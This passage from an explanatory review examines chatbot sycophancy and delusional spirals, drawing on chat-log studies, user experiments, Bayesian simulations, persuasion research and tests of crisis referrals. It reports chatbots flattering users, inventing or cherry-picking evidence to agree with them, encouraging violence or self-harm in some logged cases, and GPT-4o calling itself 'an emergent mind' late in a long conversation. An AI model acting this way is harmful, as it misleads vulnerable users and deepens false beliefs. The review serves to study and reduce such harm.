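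Users in the study expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. According to the team's later summary, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of these cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like a mix-up of the two figures. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. The counts of violent and suicidal user messages are more reliable because two researchers read every message that the coder had flagged as either.

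Since all 19 people reported harm, the study cannot show whether sycophancy is more common in harmful conversations than in harmless ones, or how many people receive the same replies and come to no harm. Perhaps chatbots flatter everyone in 70% of their messages, and these people differed from other users in their sleep, isolation or illness. Where the logs identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

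A study by Sharma and others, summarised by Augustin and colleagues, covers a much wider range of users. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. Sycophantic validation was the main way this happened. These results suggest that the replies Moore and colleagues found are unusual, at least for Claude, but they don't show what happened to the users after the conversations.

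### Which side drives the spiral

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same set of messages to examine whether the users or the chatbots kept the delusions going. An automatic coder marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. That difference does not show which side kept the delusions going, because a chatbot could produce many delusional messages just by following the user's lead.

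The team therefore built a statistical model of how each message affects later ones. It assumes that a delusional message gives a push to both speakers, that the push fades with each turn, and that pushes arriving close together add up. For either speaker, the chance that the next message will be delusional is given by

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the speaker's baseline, z₁ is what remains of the pushes from the speaker's own earlier messages, and z₂ is what remains of the pushes from the other side. The β values measure how strongly each push counts. This gives four kinds of influence:

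| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly raises the odds that the chatbot will produce one, but this effect fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker and overtakes it after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on itself is the largest on average. Its earlier delusional messages roughly triple the odds that it will produce another (an increase of 1.09 in log-odds), while its average effect on the user multiplies the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 1.5. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, earlier delusional output from the same chatbot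 had raised the odds more than sevenfold.

The biggest influence here is the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier text, which the usual explanation of sycophancy towards the user does not fully account for. Once the chatbot has written that a user has discovered a new branch of physics, that claim becomes part of the conversation from which it predicts its next reply. Mehta and colleagues conclude that companies should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one. A warning that the chatbot may agree with the user would leave out its tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

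Mehta and colleagues also checked whether the chatbots influenced the users, since users might have developed the same delusions whatever the chatbots wrote. When the team removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, the model fitted the logs much worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The chatbot's messages therefore helped to predict the user's next message, even after accounting for everything the user had written before.

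That result is evidence that these chatbots did more than echo their users, but it doesn't prove that they caused the delusions. A third factor, such as a sleepless night or a turn to a more mystical subject, could have made the chatbot's messages more delusional first and then the user's. The coding may also have exaggerated the chatbots' influence. The automatic coder read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the coder more likely to label the user's next message delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error and that they would need an experiment to establish cause, but they consider it unethical to provoke long delusional episodes for one.

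### Experiments on ordinary adults

Researchers can ethically test milder effects, such as whether a short talk with an agreeable chatbot makes healthy adults surer of themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 participants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They also compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or something illegal. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

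A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people imagined being someone whom most Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. Half read an AI reply that took that person's side, and half read one that did not. On a seven-point scale, those who read the supportive reply rated the person about two points more in the right (2.07, 95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39) and were 1.34 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

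In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were smaller but still clear. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. This may be partly because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

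Both experiments compared two chatbots, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from sycophancy raising people's confidence and how much from the less agreeable version lowering it. The comparison is still useful to companies, which have to choose how their chatbots will respond. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. According to Dohnány and colleagues, training on human ratings would turn this preference into sycophancy.

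Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar effect on opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average". An inflated self-image is closer to a grandiose delusion than confidence about a quarrel is, but most people think well of themselves without being ill.

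Batista and Griffiths themselves wanted to know whether a chatbot could mislead people without flattering them, simply by choosing which evidence to show. They begin with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

A reasoner's confidence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence depends on their earlier confidence and on how well the hypothesis predicts that evidence. If the evidence is a fair sample of the world, the reasoner gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the hypothesis the user has just stated. A user who reasons this way and takes the examples for a fair sample becomes more confident in the hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

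Suppose someone thinks a rule is equally likely to be "numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, but if it is ten times as likely under the first, seeing it raises the person's confidence in "going up by two" from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. Yet a chatbot that always picks examples to match the person's guess would have supplied both examples even if the true rule were "any even numbers". The person's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot chooses its examples fairly, which raises the question of whether knowing about the bias would be enough to prevent the error.

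The experiment used the same kind of puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 adults online, showed them the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and they guessed again after each. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups, with these results in four of the five:

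| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences. Their confidence rose by only about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24), much less than the calculation for an ideal reasoner predicted. The chatbot's larger effect was to keep them from doubting their guesses. Their change in confidence was 0.87 standard deviations higher than that of people whose chatbot contradicted them, and 1.92 higher than that of people who saw random sequences. More people in the random group left without giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the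 group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which may have somewhat distorted the comparison with that group.

In the fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Flattery therefore impaired their reasoning no more than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples did. This matters for designing warnings because a user watching for compliments may not notice that every example fits their belief.

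### From a firmer opinion to a delusion

The people in these experiments became more certain, but their beliefs could still change. In the number puzzle, the random group's confidence fell by 57 points after only two sequences that contradicted their beliefs, which is how a healthy person responds to contrary evidence. Someone with a delusion would have kept the belief and perhaps explained the sequences away. No experiment of this kind has shown a sycophantic chatbot turning an ordinary opinion into one that resists correction.

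The experiments also measured only part of what makes a belief a clinical problem. Mehta and colleagues point out that delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. The ideas that need treatment differ in how strongly people hold them, how much time people spend on them and how much distress the ideas cause. A study of about five minutes, like the number puzzle, can measure conviction but not whether an idea has made somebody stop sleeping or going to work. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for more than 300 hours. Over that time, small gains in certainty might add up, or users might learn to discount the praise, and a single session cannot show which is more likely.

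The results may also apply better to some chatbot users than to others. Augustin and colleagues suggest that when a previously healthy person develops a delusion, the process may be more like being drawn into a conspiracy theory or a cult than like schizophrenia. Experiments on ordinary adults are a reasonable starting point for studying such cases, but a poorer guide to people who already have psychosis and may become certain on much less evidence. The same agreement from a chatbot could do these people far more harm, or it could make little difference because they would have become convinced anyway.

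## Whether knowing about sycophancy can protect a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths describe an ideal reasoner whose only mistake is to take a sycophantic chatbot's examples for a fair sample. Telling people about the bias ought to correct that mistake. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on simulated users who reason perfectly. They conclude that warnings and awareness campaigns may make delusional spirals rarer but probably won't eliminate them. That is correct but understates the benefit, because in their model a user who fully understands the chatbot avoids most of the risk.

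### The simulated conversation

A user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, H, such as whether vaccines are safe. In truth they are, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of her conversation with a bot has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot privately receives two new pieces of evidence, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
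3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it is sycophantic, and gives whichever report best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The bot supports whatever she said last and does not try to persuade her either way. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of π, from 0 to 1.

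They cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for π as a rough guide to real chatbots. That may be too high for a bot that ignores the truth to agree. According to Batista and Griffiths, the study behind the estimate found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

### How a trusting user goes wrong

Chandra and colleagues first simulated a naive user, who reasons perfectly but assumes that the bot is impartial. To her, a message supporting the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true (0.6) as if it isn't (0.4), so it multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A message supporting the truth divides them by 1.5. She starts at even odds, and 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1. Eleven messages are not quite enough to take her there, but twelve are:

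1.5¹¹ ≈ 86.5, or 98.9% confidence

1.5¹² ≈ 129.7, or 99.2% confidence

These are net figures, so she needs twelve more messages for the falsehood than against it. An impartial bot seldom gets her that far, because 60% of its messages support the truth. With a sycophantic bot, her belief affects what she says, which affects what the bot tells her. If the bot is sycophantic half the time, 45% of its messages support the falsehood while she is undecided. One such message raises her confidence in the falsehood to 60%, and the share of messages supporting it rises to half. After a second, the share is more than half, and she tends to drift towards certainty. Users whose first messages happen to support the truth drift the other way, and the simulated conversations split sharply into these two groups.

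A bot that never lies can still choose which true facts to report. In each round it has two facts, each with a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When the user voices the falsehood, a fully sycophantic bot can support it with a true fact in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. In the remaining 36% of rounds, both facts support the truth, and the sycophantic bot has to report one of them.

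Chandra and colleagues found that both kinds of sycophantic bot caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one, even at π = 0.1. Truthfulness reduced the number of spirals but did not prevent them. A bot that fabricated at random, regardless of what the user said, also caused spirals. It caused fewer than the sycophantic fabricator at every π above zero, so agreeing with the user added to the harm done by false statements.

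The model can be solved exactly for the naive user, so the percentages below are calculated from the paper's settings rather than taken from its charts. They give the chance that she ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood in a conversation with no time limit, so the rates within 100 rounds are somewhat lower.

| How often the bot is sycophantic (π) | Bot that may fabricate | Bot that tells only truths |
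|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 75% | 42% | 11% |
| Always | 50% | 15% |
| Average over all levels | 28% | 7% |

### What the informed user does differently

The informed user knows how the bot chooses its messages but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then uses each message to update her beliefs about both the bot and the vaccines.

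Suppose a user is 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and she knows that her bot is always sycophantic but states only true facts. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot could find a supporting fact in 84% of rounds if she were right and in 64% if she were wrong. Its agreement therefore multiplies her odds by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31, and she would need 17 such messages to reach 99%, compared with 12 for a naive user. If the bot contradicts her, her odds should fall by a factor of 2.25, more than a naive user's would, because this bot contradicts her only when it can't find a supporting fact. If she knows instead that the bot always fabricates to please her, its agreement gives her no information, so she stays at 50% and avoids the falsehood without learning the truth.

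When the bot could fabricate, informed users spiraled far less often than naive users at every level of sycophancy (π). They still spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but spirals became rarer from 0.6 upwards.

Extreme sycophancy is easier to detect because the bot's replies follow the user's opinions too closely. If she voices each of two views about half the time, an impartial bot agrees with her in about 50% of rounds, while a bot that always fabricates to please her agrees in all of them. An impartial bot would agree ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 such runs, so she soon stops listening to the extreme one. A bot that fabricates in 30% of rounds (π = 0.3) agrees in 65% of them. Six or seven agreements out of ten would not seem suspicious, since an impartial bot agrees at least six times in more than a third of such runs.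 She also has good reason to keep listening to a moderately sycophantic bot, because many of its messages are honest, but she then believes some of the fabricated ones too.

When the two remedies were combined, informed users talking to a truth-only bot still had fewer spirals than naive users did, but their rate rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Surprisingly, the truth-only bot misled informed users more than the fabricating bot did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications, and the agreement rates support this. Even when it is always sycophantic, a truth-only bot agrees with a wavering user in only 74% of rounds, about as often as a fabricating bot that is sycophantic half the time. Making a chatbot more accurate without making it less sycophantic could therefore remove a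 wary user's best evidence of its sycophancy.

### How much risk remains

Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result in economics, "Bayesian persuasion", in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. But there is a limit to how often anyone can mislead a reasoner who knows the strategy. Their paper does not calculate that limit for the informed user, although it follows from two standard results in probability.

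Let R be her odds on the falsehood. Bayes' rule gives

new R = R × P(message | falsehood) / P(message | truth)

The truth hypothesis is correct, so each message arrives with probability P(message | truth). The average new R is the sum of each possible value times that probability. P(message | truth) cancels, leaving R times the sum of P(message | falsehood) over all messages. That sum is 1, so R does not change on average. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves this property for odds of this kind. With an impartial bot, for example, R is multiplied on average by 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1/1.5 = 1.

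Her odds therefore behave like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits how often such a gambler can get rich. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts it in plain terms, the chance of *ever* doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half. In the same way, the chance of ever multiplying it by 99 is at most 1/99. The informed user starts at odds of 1, so

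P(she ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood) ≤ 1/99 ≈ 1.01%

This limit holds however long she talks to the bot. It also holds whether the bot fabricates or tells only truths, provided she knows which kind it is. A naive user has no such protection, because she has the probabilities wrong. When she voices the falsehood to a fully sycophantic bot that tells only truths, her odds in favour of the falsehood are multiplied on average by 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 / 1.5 = 1.2, so on average they rise.

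The 1.01% limit applies to her average risk over the levels of π that she considered possible at the start. Her risk can be higher at some levels if it is lower at others, which fits the rise and fall in the simulations with the fabricating bot. With the truth-only bot, the rate rises with π, and by the same argument, her risk is at most about 2% at π = 0.5 and 3.4% at π = 0.7. On average, full knowledge cuts the risk to at most about 1%, from 28% with the fabricating bot and 7% with the truth-only bot.

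Even an impartial bot leaves a risk of 0.8%, because evidence sometimes misleads by chance. This is slightly below Ville's limit of 1.01% because the twelfth message takes the odds past 99, to about 130. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) identifies this kind of "overshoot" as the main reason the limit is loose when evidence arrives in separate steps.

The statistically significant increases that Chandra and colleagues found among informed users are compatible with this limit, because at rates this low, 10,000 conversations are enough to detect a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point. The team describes some of the increases as small but argues that they matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". However, multiplying the simulated rates by the number of ChatGPT users would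 not reliably estimate how many people are affected, because the rates depend on a 50% starting belief and a strength of evidence that the team chose arbitrarily. The team does report that other settings gave similar patterns.

### How the simulated user differs from a person

The assumption that users start at even odds matters most for the beliefs reported in clinics. Few people start out undecided about whether they live in a computer simulation. A naive user who gave the idea one chance in 1,000 would need 29 net messages, not 12, to become 99% sure of it. She would also hardly ever voice it, so a sycophantic bot would mostly support her disbelief. The model therefore suits open questions, such as whether a new idea in mathematics is any good, better than bizarre beliefs. It can explain a bizarre belief only if something else first makes the idea plausible, such as an emerging illness,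 a drug or a chatbot that brings the idea up itself.

The simulated user also gets information only from the bot, whereas a real user can search the web or ask a friend. Checking can protect people, depending on what they check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company wants its chatbot to seem as reliable as advertised, and users can check the answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best with a chatbot that is sycophantic in some of its answers. A person who looks up only what she doubts will miss the falsehoods she already agrees with. Checking every answer at the same rate doesn't make honesty best for the company either, because it then gains by exaggerating in the other direction.

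The simulated user also has no preference about what is true. A real person who longs to hear from a dead brother, or to have made a great discovery, may give a chatbot's agreement too much weight and resent any sign that it is flattering her. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy grew sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both grew suspicious but continued their conversations with the chatbot.

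The 1% limit also holds only if she understands correctly how the bot behaves. The simulated bot responds only to her latest opinion, but in the real chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the strongest influence over time was the chatbot's own earlier messages. A user who has learned only that chatbots agree with people might mistake the chatbot's consistency with itself for independent confirmation, and the limit would then no longer apply to her.

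Chandra and colleagues call their ideal reasoners a theoretical upper bound on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. They argue that if perfect reasoning doesn't prevent spirals, nobody should be surprised that ordinary reasoning doesn't. This is a persuasive argument against blaming the victims, but the bound isn't strict, because people can also resist by updating their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Someone who ignores whatever chatbots tell her will never spiral, but she won't learn anything from them either.

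The simulated user still responds normally to contrary evidence, so her spiral is not a delusion in the psychiatric sense. If she switched to an impartial source and trusted it, about 60 messages would bring her confidence down from 99% to 50% on average. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that the simulation reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question, which leaves open how often such spirals happen to real people. Its headline overstates the method, since Chandra and colleagues ran simulations and did not prove a theorem.

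### Whether people discount flattery

It is unclear whether real people can absorb a warning as completely as the simulated user does. One large experiment suggests that many people already discount some sycophancy without a warning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot. Some talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

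The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people leaning in opposite directions ended up making choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. If they had taken the arguments at face value, they should have moved further apart, as 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted. The extra-sycophantic chatbot did not clearly bring people's choices closer together, but it did not drive them apart either.

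Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which people expect flattery from a chatbot and correct for the usual amount, but are misled by any flattery beyond that. Consistent with the model, the ordinary chatbot brought choices closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. But the experiment did not measure what participants expected, and the chatbot's useful facts may have been enough to bring choices together without any correction for flattery. The decisions were also brief and mostly impersonal, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity is involved.

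If their explanation is right, regular users already allow for the flattery that a general notice would warn them about. They would gain more from learning that a particular chatbot or conversation has become unusually sycophantic. In the mathematical model of the informed user, the guarantee of protection also depends on how strongly she believes that the warning applies to her. Suppose she sees only a 5% chance that it correctly describes her own chatbot, and otherwise assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Ville's inequality then guarantees only that her risk is below about 20%. Her actual risk may be much lower, since she can still learn from the replies, but such a weak guarantee is of little use. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered people's trust in a chatbot without clearly changing their view of their own quarrel, so real users may absorb much less of a warning than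 the simulated user does.

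## Information overload from long replies and long conversations

The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model receives one piece of evidence at a time and weighs it perfectly. A real chatbot can produce several hundred words in a few seconds, and some people in the reported cases exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one. Along with sycophancy, information overload (more or denser material than a person can take in and check) may therefore strengthen false beliefs.

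The hypothesis has four parts, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Dense replies contain more claims than a reader can check.
2. Elaborate wording makes a weak idea seem substantial.
3. Warnings and helplines get lost in long text.
4. Months of messages crowd out sleep and other people.

No study yet shows that information overload causes delusions. Experiments on ordinary adults have tested whether dense replies persuade people and whether complicated conversations tire them. Researchers have measured where helplines appear in long replies, but not whether readers miss them. The idea that chatting takes time away from sleep and other people comes from case reports and clinicians' observations.

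### More claims than a reader can check

The best evidence on dense replies comes from a study of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Each model used one of eight strategies, chosen at random, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change.

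The denser replies were often less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That works out at nine or more inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the team told another model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. A chatbot that gave many true but one-sided facts might therefore be just as persuasive, much as selective truths misled the simulated users.

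*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later series of experiments, came closer to testing the effect of length. The researchers compared AI models with champion debaters, then restricted the AI to the debaters' pace. Its average reply shrank from 294 words to 55 and arrived after about a minute and a half instead of almost at once. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, from roughly 14. Because length and speed changed together, the drop could be due to the shorter text or to the extra time people had to think of objections.

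Participants were very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Participants also had little chance to check. Thirty-seven claims over six or seven exchanges is nearly six per reply. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take over an hour, but a typical conversation in the first of these experiments lasted 14 minutes.

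However, dense replies could persuade people without overloading them. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Overload would be involved only if people stopped judging the arguments and treated their number as a sign of strength. Opinions formed with so little scrutiny usually fade quickly, so the AI's influence might have been expected to fade faster than the human persuaders'. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, compared with 5% of the humans'. Both remaining effects were small, so this is a weak test, but it doesn't support the overload explanation.

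### Elaborate wording and tiring conversations

The same experiments provide little evidence that wordiness alone persuades people. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of words did. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and neither difference explained its advantage.

In a delusional spiral, a paragraph about "resonance" between a user and an awakening AI may contain nothing that can be checked, unlike a political claim about hospital waiting times. The persuasion studies counted only checkable claims, so they can't show whether impressive language makes an empty idea more convincing. One of their results suggests that it might, because inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

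Complicated conversations take more mental effort. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 adults answered a chatbot's questions before making an unrelated choice. In the simple version, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. In the complex version, it described four musicians in terms of one another, so people had to remember the first three to understand the fourth. People rated the complex version as much more mentally demanding (d = 0.85 in one part of the study and 1.08 in the other).

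In two of three tests, the complex version also strengthened the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It did not make people more likely to stick with an existing option. Mental effort can therefore affect some judgements made soon afterwards, but this chatbot asked people to do arithmetic and remember the results, whereas a long, flattering reply may be easy to read.

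In real conversations, longer replies are not consistently harder to understand. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) examines how often users repeated a request or said a reply had confused them in more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money or health. Users generally repeated requests less often when replies were longer, and the odds were about a quarter lower for each extra 100 words in the average reply. In financial conversations, longer replies went with more confusion if they were also dense, with many content words (such as nouns and verbs) for each function word (such as "the" or "of"). Health conversations did not show this pattern, but users discussing psychological topics had 1.5 times the odds of saying they were confused.

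This method detects only people who realise that they are confused. A man who reads 300 fluent words about his theory of physics and feels that he has understood them will not ask for clarification, and users like him matter most here. An experiment by Friedman and others, which Wang and colleagues cite, is more relevant because it measured whether people caught mistakes. When an AI's reasoning was wrong, people detected the error most accurately if its explanation was of medium length. Very short replies may give readers too little to check, so shortening replies may not solve the problem on its own.

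Another experiment they cite counts against the hypothesis. Wu and others found that longer dialogues and more information increased mental load, which made people more inclined to stop using the chatbot. People in delusional spirals instead carry on for weeks. Either they do not experience the text as a burden, or something else, such as affection or excitement, outweighs the burden.

### Helplines two-thirds of the way down

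People may stop reading a long reply before they reach its crisis referral. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) sent eight models 840 short messages based on questionnaires for depression and anxiety, ranging from no symptom to a severe one. The replies averaged 358 words, with model averages ranging from 145 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 808 for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. When a reply gave a helpline, the helpline appeared on average 66% of the way through. In the Gemma replies that gave one, an average of 885 words came before the first helpline, which would take most people three or four minutes to read.

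Guidelines for mental health first aid, which teach ordinary people to support somebody in distress, advise against overwhelming the person with information. Benson and colleagues think users are more likely to miss a helpline placed late in a reply. That is plausible, but the study did not test it with readers. A number at the end of a reply might be easier to find than one in the middle, because it sits just above the box where the user types. Also, six of the eight models were small models with downloadable weights, and the messages described depression and anxiety, not psychosis.

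For many users, the larger problem may be that the reply contains no helpline at all. Half of the models rarely gave one. When the team told the models to play a fictional character, referrals of all kinds fell, in most models by more than half. Ms. A and the 19-year-old patient both named their chatbots. If long conversations tend to turn a chatbot into a character, they may make it less likely to give a referral, as well as making users more likely to miss one.

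### Why early psychosis may add to the risk

Mental disorders often impair concentration, as Benson and colleagues note, so even a reply of ordinary length may be too much for someone who is becoming ill. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) describes a symptom more specific to psychosis, difficulty telling which thoughts are one's own. A chatbot that restates a user's idea in a longer, more polished form could make it harder for someone with this symptom to remember who thought of what.

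People in this state are also hungry for answers, as the Vanderbilt researcher Julia Sheffield observed, and they may not know whether their strange experiences are real or symptoms of illness. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, point out that this uncertainty is itself distressing and that a chatbot can resolve it wrongly by organising confused experiences into a system. A long reply gives the chatbot more room to do this and contains more stray details, any of which the person may take as a sign.

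However, people with psychosis tend to jump to conclusions. If a single sentence of agreement is enough to convince someone, shortening chatbot replies would achieve little. Nobody has yet measured how people in early psychosis read replies of different lengths.

### Time away from sleep and other people

Long hours of use are another kind of overload. Allan Brooks chatted for 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day if all of them fell within the three weeks of his delusion. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe harm that builds up over days or weeks as a person uses a chatbot compulsively, sleeps badly, sees fewer people and thinks about little else. This can happen even if no single reply looks unsafe.

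Similar worries predate most of the reported cases. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles on chatbots as therapists. Some raised concerns that users would come to prefer a chatbot's constant availability to human company, or that notifications and too much information would overwhelm them. These articles did not test those concerns. The case reports can't settle the matter either, because lost sleep and withdrawal can also be signs of the illness itself.

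A chatbot could at least suggest a break. Sterna and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a simulated user who was isolated, short of sleep and becoming psychotic. Only 93 of the 449 replies advised him to use the chatbot less or to stop, and 75 of those came from three Claude models. The two versions of GPT-5.1 in the test eventually identified him as unwell but never gave this advice.

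### How a long history changes the replies

Long conversations affect the chatbot as well as the reader. A chatbot bases each reply on the text that fits in its context window. The first version of ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a conversation. Some newer models can use several hundred thousand, and some products also carry memories from one chat to the next. Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without this continuity.

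To test how a long conversation history changes a chatbot's replies, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee gradually became convinced that he was living in a computer simulation. The team then tested five models with no history, the first 50 turns or the full conversation, presenting GPT-5's replies as each model's own. Each model answered the same 12 messages at every length, including one about giving up psychiatric medication. With the full history, it also answered four more. Raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

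| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change; risky from the first message |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Less risk, more safety |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. It denied being conscious when asked at the start, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full conversation.

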